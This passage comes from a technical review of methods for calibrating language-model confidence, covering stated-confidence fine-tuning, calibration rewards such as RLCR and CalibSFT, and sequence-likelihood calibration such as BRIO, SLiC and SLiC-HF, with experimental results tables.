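| Probability of "True" after the answer, fine-tuned | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
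| One constant for all answers | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

On the questions with several answers, stated confidence did best by a wide margin. The constant is a weak baseline there, because Lin and colleagues chose it to fit the harder training questions. The constant's two scores imply that GPT-3 got about 58% of these test questions right, so a constant of 58% would have had a Brier score of 24.4. Stated confidence did slightly better than that even though it was too low on average, so GPT-3 must also have learned to tell easier questions from harder ones. But this advantage is not robust, since a second comparison in the same paper gives stated confidence a worse Brier score of 29.0 on this set (and 12.7 on multiplication and division). On multiplication and division, the untrained probability of the answer had the lowest Brier score.

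Part of what GPT-3 learned was simple. In the second comparison, a formula using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format did almost as well as GPT-3 on the questions with several answers (29.7), but clearly worse on multiplication and division (17.7). Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with 50 examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, averaging its five most probable numbers, weighted by probability, instead of taking the number it wrote. Calibration was nearly the same as with fine-tuning. They see this as a sign that GPT-3 already represented something related to its chance of being right and only had to learn to express it.

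### Grades of individual answers

The grade of a single answer is a noisier target, but it can teach a model to recognise its own errors. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) collected answers from Llama 2 and Mistral models to about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets and graded each answer as right or wrong. They then trained the models to predict, with a yes or no, whether a given answer was correct. The confidence is the probability of "yes", not a number the model writes. As with the "I am sure" labels, cross-entropy is lowest when this probability equals the chance that the answer is right.

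Kapoor and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter, the small set of added weights also used in the GRAIT experiments. The software can switch the adapter off while the model answers and on when it rates the answer, so the training does not affect accuracy. They tried between 200 and 20,000 training examples. About 1,000 were enough to beat both asking the untrained model a yes-or-no question and measuring the agreement among ten sampled answers. Adding more examples helped less after about 5,000.

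A penalty for changing the model's original answer probabilities made confidence much more accurate, cutting the average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%. It only slightly improved the ranking of answers, with AUROC rising from 70.2% to 71.6%. The adapter also helped. A small network trained on the last layer of the unchanged model did well on multiple-choice questions, but it did worse than the adapter when Kapoor and colleagues removed the options and had the models answer freely.

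To find out what the models had learned, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong options but kept the original labels, so that only the question could predict the label. A model trained on this data still did about as well as the small network, though much worse than one trained on the real answers. Much of the learned confidence therefore depends on how hard the question is, and the rest on the answer. Learning to estimate confidence does not seem to require a model to have special access to its own knowledge, because a trained Mistral 7B ranked Llama 2 7B's answers better than a trained Llama 2 7B did.

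On programming problems, which the training data did not cover, AUROC rose from 66% to 85% for Mistral 7B and from 57% to 80% for Llama 2 7B. ECE fell from 70% to 21% for Mistral but rose from 41% to 46% for Llama 2. Llama 2 solved only 3% of the problems, so its AUROC was calculated from very few correct answers.

Kapoor and colleagues also ran a user study in which 181 people took a multiple-choice test with help from Mistral 7B. Participants followed the model more often when its trained confidence was high and mostly ignored confidence scores drawn at random. Seeing the scores helped the weakest participants most and had less effect on average accuracy.

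### A Brier loss on confidence tokens

ConfTuner also needs only one grade per answer, but it trains the model to write a number. Li and colleagues had each model answer HotpotQA questions and state its confidence, from 0 to 100 for Llama and from 0 to 9 for the other two models. They then trained each model with the averaged Brier penalty described earlier. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and four datasets the models had not trained on: GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated steps.

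| In % | ECE, original | ECE, ConfTuner | AUROC, original | AUROC, ConfTuner | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.7 | 10.8 | 59.2 | 67.4 | 59.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 68.6 | 56.7 | 56.1 |
| Ministral 8B | 43.9 | 18.8 | 52.2 | 68.1 | 53.9 | 53.3 |

Calibration and discrimination improved for all three models, but accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.3 points. ConfTuner also had better averages than two earlier methods that need far more data. SaySelf takes its targets from the agreement among 100 sampled answers per question, or nine million answers in total, while ConfTuner used 2,000. LACIE trains on preferences for answers that are either right and confident or wrong and unconfident. It lowered Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA from 36% to 19%.

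Training did not always come close to the optimum in the theorem. On HotpotQA, the dataset used for training, Llama's ECE fell from 48% to 4%, but Qwen's fell only from 63% to 42%. Always stating Qwen's overall accuracy as its confidence would have brought its ECE close to zero.

Llama's stated confidence was less reliable when it came before the answer, with an average AUROC of 64.3% instead of 67.4% and an ECE of 17.7% instead of 10.8%. This agrees with the finding by Kapoor and colleagues that part of the information comes from the answer. The improved ranking also carried over to the words "high", "medium" and "low", which were not in the training targets, so the models had learned more than a habit of writing particular numbers. In that test, Llama's average AUROC was 65% with ConfTuner and 57% without it.

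### Confidence in long answers

A single confidence score does not suit a long answer whose claims differ in certainty. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers give calibrated probabilities for the answers to related questions. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs with statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance", then applied reinforcement learning. During this stage, a second language model read each paragraph in place of a person and assigned probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was based on the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true answer.

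The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the true answer, which is $-0.36$ for a probability of 0.7 and $-2.30$ for 0.1. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule. A paragraph scores highest if it leaves the reader certain about the questions the model can answer correctly and unsure about the rest.

People can disagree about what a phrase like "probably" means. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, represent the confidence that readers perceive in a statement as a distribution instead of a single number. Without fine-tuning the model that answers, their method corrects the average of this distribution using graded answers, looks up hedging phrases that convey the corrected confidence, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. The method reduced calibration error by up to 58% on the kinds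 of task used to fit the correction.

Yeh and colleagues also propose a score, Faithfulness Divergence, that penalises misplaced confidence more when readers agree on the level of confidence. Unlike the log score, it is not proper. When readers agree closely on an average confidence of $m$, the penalty approaches $(1-m)/(2m)$ for a right answer and $m/(2(1-m))$ for a wrong one. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, the expected penalty is lowest at $m=0.75$, so the score favours underconfident wording.

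### A calibration reward

Reinforcement learning can train answers and stated confidence together. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduced RLCR, a reward that gives one point for a right answer and subtracts a Brier penalty. A right answer with confidence 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 with confidence 0.9 and 0.09 with confidence 0.3.

Wang and colleagues reran RLCR on Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering. The model writes eight responses to each mathematics question, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight state a confidence of 0.9, the group provides no evidence of whether a lower confidence would have received a higher reward.

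Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B and two other reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Numbers written this rarely get very small gradients, as explained earlier. Wang and colleagues also prove that if a model writes one number with probability $1-\varepsilon$, the sizes of the gradients on all the numbers add up to at most $2\varepsilon$. For a model that writes 0.95 in 98% of cases, this limit is 0.04, however far 0.95 is from the truth.

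After RLCR, stated confidence was still concentrated in a few values, with the three most common making up about two thirds of the responses on mathematics tests. Accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

### CalibSFT

CalibSFT widens the range of stated confidence before reinforcement learning starts. Wang and colleagues computed mixed targets for responses to 36,915 mathematics questions. Each target is halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own grade. They then balanced the training data so that it had 349 responses for each of 100 target values.

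In a smaller experiment with 5,400 responses, they varied the weight of the success rate in the target. A weight of 0 uses only the grade of the individual response, as Kapoor and colleagues did. A weight of 1 gives every response to a question the same target, much as Lin and colleagues did for all questions in a sub-task.

| Weight of the success rate (scores × 100) | AUROC, mathematics | Brier score, mathematics | AUROC, other tasks | Brier score, other tasks |
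|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.10 | 32.49 | 59.20 | 38.92 |
| 0.5 | 79.68 | 17.74 | 67.81 | 30.82 |
| 1 | 73.29 | 19.90 | 57.22 | 35.72 |

The mixture beat both pure versions on every measure. Grades alone gave a poor Brier score, as the theory predicts for cross-entropy on written numbers. Kapoor and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the probability of "yes" directly.

The training data include wrong responses because the model has to learn to state low confidence after its errors. CalibSFT trains on the stated confidence in every response, but on the reasoning and answer only when the response is right, to avoid teaching the model the errors themselves. The two parts of the loss have equal weight because the few confidence tokens would otherwise barely affect a loss computed over thousands of reasoning tokens. Wang and colleagues tested these choices on eight mathematics benchmarks.

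| In % | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence tokens only | 43.56 | 74.62 | 17.43 |
| All tokens of all responses, no reweighting | 58.49 | 61.66 | 27.65 |
| All tokens of all responses, equal weight for the two parts | 58.46 | 76.67 | 16.87 |
| Right responses only, equal weight | 59.89 | 77.58 | 16.98 |
| CalibSFT | 58.51 | 79.93 | 14.23 |

Equal weighting made the largest difference to calibration. Leaving out wrong reasoning improved AUROC and ECE but hardly changed accuracy (58.51% against 58.46%), so imitating wrong solutions seems to have done little harm to accuracy. Training on the confidence tokens alone cut accuracy by almost 16 points from the original 59.32%. ConfTuner's main loss also applies only to confidence tokens, but it reduced accuracy far less, perhaps because ConfTuner used a small adapter and short training runs.

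The case for balancing the targets is weaker. Compared with using unbalanced data, balancing lowered ECE from 16.41% to 14.23%, but it also lowered AUROC from 81.74% to 79.92% and slightly raised the Brier score. It made the model use many more confidence values. Wang and colleagues argue that this variety helps later reinforcement learning, but the comparison covers only SFT.

### Results with and without reinforcement learning

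The main experiment tested Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight other tasks, including trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. All training used mathematics questions. "Reward for correctness" is ordinary reinforcement learning, without a reward for calibration.

| Mathematics, scores × 100 | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.32 | 71.90 | 33.20 | 34.36 |
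| Reward for correctness | 64.16 | 73.16 | 31.10 | 31.52 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.51 | 79.93 | 17.30 | 14.23 |
| RLCR | 65.33 | 82.36 | 14.43 | 14.46 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.20 | 86.32 | 12.77 | 8.59 |

| Other tasks, scores × 100 | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.36 | 65.71 | 45.15 | 46.94 |
| Reward for correctness | 43.88 | 64.19 | 50.29 | 51.52 |
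| CalibSFT alone | 46.37 | 61.20 | 29.15 | 25.49 |
| RLCR | 43.96 | 69.38 | 31.14 | 31.17 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 45.71 | 71.31 | 23.24 | 18.20 |

On mathematics, CalibSFT alone cut ECE by more than half and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On the other tasks, it also brought confidence closer to accuracy, but the trained model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones less reliably than the original model's.

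The averages also obscure a large increase in calibration error on easy questions. Qwen3-8B gets about 95% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems right, and CalibSFT raised its ECE on them from 3.35% to 30.61%. With accuracy that high, almost all of this error must be underconfidence. Balancing probably contributed, because training on equal numbers of examples for every target pulls confidence towards the middle of the scale. Adding RLCR reduced the ECE to 2.81%.

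Combining CalibSFT with RLCR did better than RLCR alone on every average. A model that always states 50% has a Brier score of 25 on any task. On the other tasks, CalibSFT alone and RLCR alone both did worse than that, and only the combination did better.

Starting from CalibSFT also improved the average AUROC, Brier score and ECE of four other reinforcement learning methods. With RLCR, the gains persisted over three further training runs. But combining the two took about twice as much computation as RLCR alone, because sampling the responses for CalibSFT took about 147 GPU-hours and a full RLCR run took 127. A longer RLCR run with the same total budget would be a fairer control.

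The better ranking makes the model more useful when it can refuse to answer. Wang and colleagues used half of the questions to find a confidence threshold that keeps risk below a chosen limit with 95% certainty. With a risk limit of 10% on mathematics, the model could answer 31% of the questions with RLCR and 63% with the combination, while a perfect ranking would have allowed 82%. On the other tasks, no threshold for RLCR alone met a risk limit of 20%, so the model had to refuse every question, whereas with the combination it could answer 20% of them.

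### Supervised training against reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues attribute CalibSFT's lower AUROC on other tasks to the limited generalisation of supervised training. The drop was largest on factual recall, where AUROC fell from 75.8% to 64.1% on TriviaQA and from 74.9% to 64.3% on PopQA. On LiveBench's reasoning tasks, AUROC rose from 61.8% to 69.9%. RLCR also used only mathematics for training, but it raised AUROC to 81.7% on TriviaQA and 76.9% on PopQA.

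ConfTuner, which uses a different loss, had a similar problem when Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on GSM8K instead of HotpotQA. The model's AUROC on TriviaQA was 59.8%, slightly below the original model's 60.2%, and on HotpotQA it fell from 68.8% to 65.5%. In the other direction, supervised training on HotpotQA raised AUROC on GSM8K from 50% to 70%, as much as training on GSM8K itself. The choice of training questions may therefore explain part of SFT's apparent weakness.

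Wang and colleagues' small SFT experiment with 5,400 responses raised AUROC on the other tasks from the original model's 65.7% to 67.8%, so supervised training does not always cause the drop seen after the full CalibSFT run. Reinforcement learning does not always improve AUROC on these tasks either. C3RL, one of the five reinforcement learning methods, scored only 62.2% when it started from the original model.

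Reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness alone raised accuracy on mathematics almost as much as RLCR did, but ECE stayed above 31% on mathematics and rose from 47% to 52% on the other tasks. RLCR's stated confidence was therefore better calibrated mainly because of the calibration term in its reward.

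## Sequence-likelihood calibration and its experiments

Sequence-likelihood calibration (SLiC) changes the probability a model assigns to each whole output, whereas refusal labels and stated confidence add to the text it produces. Researchers developed SLiC for tasks such as summarisation and question generation, where outputs vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong.

### Why likelihoods rank outputs poorly

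Most summarisation datasets have one reference summary per article. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives all the probability to that reference and none to any other summary, good or bad. Training never compares two summaries that both differ from the reference, although the model has to make this comparison when it writes.

In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested whether BART, fine-tuned to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles, gives better summaries a higher probability. They generated several candidate summaries per article and picked the best and the worst by ROUGE, a score that counts words and phrases shared with the reference summary. BART gave the best summary a higher probability than the worst only 54.8% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

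The problem shows up in beam search, which keeps the $k$ most probable partial outputs at each step and returns the most probable complete one. BART's ROUGE-1 score, which counts single-word matches, fell from 44.29 with 4 beams to 42.79 with 100, although a wider beam (a larger $k$) finds more probable outputs and should help if probability tracks quality. Developers usually work around this by keeping the beam narrow, correcting probabilities for length and blocking repeated phrases.

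Newer models have the same weakness. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of the reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B dropped sharply with more than two beams. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, explain such drops as a selection effect. If scores are noisy, the top-scoring candidate tends to be one whose score is too high by chance, and the error grows with the number of candidates. When they scored reasoning steps by the model's own token probabilities, search gave no benefit at any width.

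In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested Qwen and Olmo models on six benchmarks. They found that more probable answers were usually correct more often when compared across different questions in a dataset, but they found no consistent relationship between probability and correctness among several answers to the same question. BRIO and SLiC both train models to make this second kind of comparison, ranking several outputs for the same input.

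### BRIO

BRIO came out a few months before SLiC. The model writes candidate summaries $S_1,S_2,\dots$ for each training article, and the trainer sorts them from highest to lowest ROUGE. A contrastive loss then compares every pair:

$$\sum_{i<j}\max\bigl(0,\;f(S_j)-f(S_i)+(j-i)\lambda\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the log-probability of a summary divided by a power of its length. A pair adds nothing to the loss once $f$ is higher for the better summary by a margin that grows with the difference in rank. Liu and colleagues combined this loss with ordinary cross-entropy and got the best results when the contrastive loss had 100 times the weight of the cross-entropy. When they used the contrastive loss alone, the model lost the ability to write summaries, though it could still score them.

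After this training, the model ranked the best candidate above the worst 79.6% of the time. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.29 to 47.78 with 4 beams, and widening the beam to 100 now raised it to 48.23. The average rank correlation between probability and ROUGE among a model's own candidates rose from 0.05, but was still only 0.18.

Comparing candidates also removed an unwanted phrase from the summaries. About 3% of the reference summaries in the test set contain the words "click here", left over from web pages. BART included the phrase in 96 of its summaries and the BRIO model in none, probably because candidates with the phrase rarely scored well.

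BRIO's token probabilities also became better calibrated, with ECE falling from 0.41 to 0.27. But a word counted as correct in this test only if it matched the reference, so a true statement in different words would count as an error.

### The SLiC algorithm

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, turned the idea into a separate stage after fine-tuning:

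1. Fine-tune a model on the reference outputs as usual.
2. Use it to write a set of candidates for every training input. Most experiments used 15, from beam search.
3. Score how similar each candidate is to the reference.
4. Continue training with a calibration loss, which compares the candidates, plus a regularisation loss, which keeps the model close to its fine-tuned state.

The fine-tuned model generates the candidates once, before this last stage of training, and they stay the same throughout, so the slow step of generating text isn't repeated.

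For step 3, Zhao and colleagues compare texts in the model's own internal representations. The model computes a vector for each token, given the input and the preceding text. For each span of $n$ tokens in the candidate, the algorithm finds the most similar span in the reference, and the average similarity is the precision $P_n$. Matching in the other direction, from reference to candidate, gives the recall $R_n$. The total score is

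$$s(y)=\sum_{n\in\{1,2,4,8\}}\frac{2P_nR_n}{P_n+R_n}$$

This needs no separate scoring model. It also differs from ROUGE, which Zhao and colleagues use for evaluation, so training does not directly optimise the test score.

They tried four calibration losses. Let $\ell(y)=\log p(y\mid x)$ be the log-likelihood of an output, and let $y_+$ and $y_-$ be two candidates for the same input, with $y_+$ more similar to the reference. The rank loss requires a fixed lead $\beta$:

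$$L_{\text{rank}}=\max\bigl(0,\;\beta-\ell(y_+)+\ell(y_-)\bigr)$$

The margin loss makes the required lead proportional to the difference in similarity:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=\max\bigl(0,\;\beta\,[s(y_+)-s(y_-)]-\ell(y_+)+\ell(y_-)\bigr)$$

The list-wise rank loss has the form of BRIO's loss. It sorts all candidates by similarity and sums over the pairs:

$$L_{\text{list}}=\sum_{i<j}\max\bigl(0,\;\beta(j-i)-\ell(y_i)+\ell(y_j)\bigr)$$

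The expected reward loss has no margin. It rescales the candidates' probabilities so that they add up to one, then maximises the average similarity under them:

$$L_{\text{reward}}=-\sum_i s(y_i)\,\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{\sum_j p(y_j\mid x)}$$

There are two choices of regulariser. One is the ordinary cross-entropy on the reference $\bar y$, and the other is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's distribution over the next token $v$ has moved from that of the fine-tuned model:

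$$L_{\text{ce}}=-\sum_t\log p(\bar y_t\mid x,\bar y_{<t}),\qquad L_{\text{KL}}=\sum_t\sum_v p(v\mid x,\bar y_{<t})\log\frac{p(v\mid x,\bar y_{<t})}{p_{\text{ft}}(v\mid x,\bar y_{<t})}$$

### Order without level

Suppose the rank loss has a margin of $\beta=2$, and the model gives the better of two outputs a log-likelihood of $-10$ and the worse one $-9$. The loss is $2+10-9=3$. If both log-likelihoods fall by 5, to $-15$ and $-14$, each output becomes about 148 times less probable, but the loss is still $2+15-14=3$.

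The loss is zero when the better output's log-likelihood is higher by at least 2, whether the two values are $-8$ and $-10$ or $-58$ and $-60$. The other three losses also depend only on relative likelihoods. The margin and list-wise losses use differences between log-likelihoods, and in the expected reward loss a common factor cancels out of the fraction. None of the four can therefore train a model toward a particular absolute level of probability.

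"Calibration" in SLiC means ranking by quality, which loosely resembles discrimination. AUROC compares right and wrong answers across different questions, while SLiC compares only candidates for the same input. A model could rank the candidates for every article perfectly and still give its best summary of a hard article a higher probability than its best summary of an easy one.

The required lead can also distort probabilities. Zhao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10 for their final models, so the loss penalises the model until the better candidate is about 22,000 times as probable as the worse one, even if the two are almost equally good. The regulariser limits such changes by pulling the model towards the reference text or its earlier probabilities, but neither depends on whether an output is true.

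*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direct conflict between ranking answers well and giving accurate probabilities. The study used right-or-wrong labels to train a small correction that maps existing confidence scores to the probability of a right answer. Adding a ranking loss sometimes helped but made the results unstable, especially the ECE. The ranking loss pushes pairs of scores apart, which can spoil a mapping that already gives accurate probabilities.

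### Results on eight tasks

Zhao and colleagues used PEGASUS, a family of Google models designed for summarisation, in four sizes from 50 million to 2 billion parameters. In four of the eight tasks, the models summarised news from CNN and the Daily Mail (CNN/DailyMail), BBC articles (XSUM), Reddit stories (RedditTIFU-long) and chats (SAMSum). In the others, they answered questions from supplied passages, wrote questions, described structured data and formed sentences from a few given concepts.

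They compared the design choices on the four summarisation tasks, using the 500-million-parameter model. The gains are relative to the fine-tuned model's average ROUGE score, which was about 32, so a gain of 4% is about 1.3 points. Other settings differed between the groups of rows, so only choices of the same kind are comparable.

| Choice | Option | Gain over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | Rank | 4.27% |
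| | Margin | 3.63% |
| | List-wise rank | 3.49% |
| | Expected reward | 3.47% |
| Regulariser | KL divergence | 4.09% |
| | Cross-entropy | 4.06% |
| | None | 3.48% |
| Similarity | ROUGE | 3.26% |
| | Internal representations | 3.20% |
| | Token embeddings, without context | 1.64% |

The rank loss did best, although it ignores how much better one candidate is than another. Training without the regulariser still achieved about 85% of the gain. BRIO also starts from a fine-tuned model, but that model could no longer write summaries after training with the contrastive loss alone.

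The choice of starting point mattered as much as the choice of loss function. Starting from the fine-tuned version with the lowest held-out loss gave a gain of 4.93%, against 3.96% for the version with the best ROUGE. Most of the difference came from CNN/DailyMail.

Calibration removed most of the harm from wider search. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for the 500-million-parameter model trained with the expected reward loss.

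| Number of beams | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, fine-tuned | 45.11 | 44.54 | 44.78 | 44.58 | 44.33 |
| CNN/DailyMail, SLiC | 45.72 | 46.46 | 46.72 | 46.81 | 46.90 |
| RedditTIFU-long, fine-tuned | 27.78 | 27.75 | 26.88 | 25.51 | 24.10 |
| RedditTIFU-long, SLiC | 30.00 | 30.24 | 30.25 | 30.31 | 30.02 |

Zhao and colleagues describe the improvement with more candidates as monotonic, which is nearly true. On XSUM, the fine-tuned model's score rose from 46.18 with one beam to 47.13 with 20, so calibration had little harm from extra beams to correct.

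SLiC also made the length correction unnecessary. On CNN/DailyMail, removing the correction lowered the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 from 44.74 to 39.37, but the SLiC model's only from 46.49 to 46.44. SLiC reduced repetition too. On RedditTIFU-long, the fine-tuned model repeated a phrase back to back in 0.90% of its summaries with the length correction and 0.26% without it. The SLiC model did so in 0.03% without the correction.

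For the final test, Zhao and colleagues applied the rank loss and KL regulariser to the largest model. They used 10 beams for the calibrated model and 5 for the fine-tuned model.

| ROUGE | Fine-tuned | SLiC |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (ROUGE-1) | 44.31 | 47.97 |
| XSUM (ROUGE-1) | 49.57 | 49.77 |
| RedditTIFU-long (ROUGE-1) | 28.73 | 32.03 |
| SAMSum (ROUGE-1) | 53.64 | 54.37 |
| Writing questions (ROUGE-L) | 52.59 | 53.28 |
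| Answering from passages (ROUGE-L) | 70.73 | 71.06 |
| Describing data (ROUGE-1) | 76.96 | 78.09 |
| Sentences from concepts (ROUGE-1) | 66.49 | 68.95 |

Every score improved, by amounts ranging from 0.2 points on XSUM to 3.7 on CNN/DailyMail. The CNN/DailyMail score is only 0.2 points above BRIO's, which came from a much smaller model. Overall, the gains did not shrink as models got larger, and calibration sometimes raised scores more than extra parameters did. On CNN/DailyMail with 5 beams, a SLiC model with 200 million parameters scored 46.18, while a fine-tuned model with 2 billion scored 45.40. On XSUM, however, the larger model scored higher, at 48.94 against 46.04.

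These scores all measure overlap with a reference, which is close to what the training rewards. They show that SLiC makes outputs more like the references, but they don't measure whether readers prefer those outputs.

### SLiC-HF: human preferences instead of references

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced similarity to a reference with human judgement. The loss keeps the rank loss and the cross-entropy regulariser:

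$$L=\max\bigl(0,\;\delta-\log p(y_+\mid x)+\log p(y_-\mid x)\bigr)-\lambda\log p(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)$$

Now $y_+$ is the output that people prefer, or that a model of their preferences ranks higher. The target $y_{\text{ref}}$ is either the reference or the best candidate.

The experiments used Reddit posts with short summaries and 64,000 human choices between pairs of summaries, which OpenAI researchers had collected for other models. The direct version of SLiC-HF trains the model on these pairs as they are. In the sample-and-rank version, the fine-tuned model generates eight summaries per post, and a separate ranking model trained on the human choices compares them in a knockout tournament. The ranking model's choice matched the human choice on 73% of held-out pairs.

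The table shows how often that ranking model preferred the output of a T5 model with 770 million parameters to the reference summary.

| | Preferred to the reference | Average words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on references | 45.0% | 23.6 | 35.1 |
| Further SFT on human-preferred summaries | 51.7% | 31.2 | 33.0 |
| Further SFT on the best of eight samples | 65.4% | 28.3 | 35.4 |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 82.9% | 41.0 | 33.8 |
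| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | 85.5% | 37.5 | 34.7 |

Learning from both the better and the worse summary helped far more than imitating the better one alone. But the model used to judge the summaries in this table also chose the training pairs for sample-and-rank, which favours that method. In the direct version, summaries kept getting longer during training, and Zhao and colleagues had to use the ranking model to decide which checkpoint to keep.

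A test with human raters avoids the circularity. On about 100 posts, raters chose the sample-and-rank summary as the best of four 73% of the time, the reference 13% of the time, and each of the two SFT models 5% of the time. ROUGE-1 was slightly lower than after ordinary SFT, so a reference-based score would not have shown this improvement.

Zhao and colleagues also compared their summaries with those of an earlier model trained by PPO, the reinforcement learning method that Cheng and colleagues used for refusals. Raters preferred SLiC-HF in 66% of cases and PPO in 34%. But the SLiC-HF summaries were longer, at 37 words against 33, and the two methods did about equally well among summaries of similar length. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the pairwise ranking model with one that scores a single summary at a time, raters preferred SLiC-HF by 56% to 44%, a difference that was not statistically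 significant.

This comparison is not controlled, because the PPO model had 6 billion parameters and a reward model of the same size, whereas SLiC-HF combined a much smaller text-generating model with an 11-billion-parameter ranking model. SLiC-HF's practical advantage is easier to establish. It needs only one model in memory once the candidates have been generated and ranked, while PPO held four models in memory during training and generated new text at every step.

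The shift argument applies to SLiC-HF's first term, and models do behave this way in training. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, tracked the log-likelihoods of preferred and rejected summaries under several preference losses. With DPO, both tended to fall together while the gap between them grew. The cause is that two summaries of the same post share many words, so a training step that changes one also moves the other. To first order, a small step changes them by amounts proportional to

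$$\Delta\ell(y_+)\propto a\,\|g_+\|^2-b\,\langle g_+,g_-\rangle,\qquad \Delta\ell(y_-)\propto a\,\langle g_+,g_-\rangle-b\,\|g_-\|^2$$

where $g_+$ and $g_-$ are the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights that the loss puts on raising one and lowering the other.

If $\|g_+\|^2=4$, $\|g_-\|^2=9$, the inner product is 5 and $a=b=1$, the change is $-1$ for the preferred output and $-4$ for the rejected one, so both become less probable. A likelihood term on the preferred output increases $a$. With $a=2$, the changes are $+3$ and $+1$, so both become more probable. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' observation that the likelihood of preferred summaries rose consistently under SLiC-HF. The gap between the two outputs grows in both cases, but whether their probabilities rise or fall depends on the likelihood term, which was added to keep the text fluent.

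### Uses and successors in 2025 and 2026

SLiC-HF survives mainly as an option in preference training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the "hinge" loss in TRL, an open-source training library. In this form, the loss compares each likelihood with that of a fixed reference model:

$$\max\left(0,\;\delta-\beta\log\frac{p(y_+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}+\beta\log\frac{p(y_-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

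This loss drops the likelihood term and no longer guarantees that the model will rank the preferred output above the rejected one. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=1$, the loss reaches zero once the preferred output's log-likelihood has risen by 10 relative to the rejected output's since the start of training. If it started 12 lower, it is then still 2 lower, and the model finds the rejected output about seven times as probable.

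Evidence that the method improves chat responses is mixed. *LSC-DPO* (2026) retested published Llama 3 8B models, including one trained with SLiC-HF, on the Arena-Hard benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge. Every preference-trained model scored below the SFT model it started from, although the same models had looked better on two other benchmarks. Quality rankings therefore depend heavily on who or what is judging.

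The original aim, likelihoods that track quality, has a clearer successor in translation. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, trained language models to maximise the Pearson correlation between the log-likelihoods $z_i$ of $k$ translations of a sentence and their quality scores $q_i$:

$$L=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{z_i-\mu_z}{\sigma_z}\cdot\frac{q_i-\mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

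Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations over the $k$ translations. Unlike the rank loss, this loss depends on how much better one translation is than another. It constrains the level of probability even less, because log-likelihoods of $-10$, $-12$ and $-14$ give the same correlation as $-110$, $-112$ and $-114$, or as $-1$, $-1.2$ and $-1.4$. Wu and colleagues therefore add an SFT term on the best translation.

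Training used about 2,000 English sentences for each target language, with 16 translations of each by GPT-4o mini. The translations were scored with CometKiwi, a model that estimates quality without a reference translation. Before training, a 7B translation model did worse using beam search with 5 beams than when CometKiwi picked the best of 10 samples. After training, beam search with 5 beams matched the best of 100 samples. On 200 translations into Chinese, native speakers preferred the trained model's version 106 times and the original model's 32 times.

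The trained models' average log-likelihood per token also agreed better with expert ratings than some dedicated quality estimators did. That test covered many source sentences, so training on comparisons between outputs for the same source sentence can also improve ranking across sentences. Separate measurements are needed to show whether sequence-level training also yields probabilities that match correctness.

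### Similarity to a reference and factual correctness

Similarity to a reference is a reasonable proxy for correctness when the right answer is short and can be phrased in only a few ways. It can also help detect a summary that omits the main event, drifts off the subject or repeats itself. In longer text, however, one wrong detail barely changes the similarity. If the reference is "The company cut 200 jobs in March", the false sentence "The company cut 300 jobs in March" shares six of its seven words, while the true sentence "In March 200 workers were laid off" shares only three. Ranking these sentences by ROUGE-1 would therefore train the model to assign a higher likelihood to the false one.

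SLiC's internal representations could capture some paraphrases that word counts miss, but they do not check facts. They gave almost the same gain as ROUGE in the comparison of design choices.

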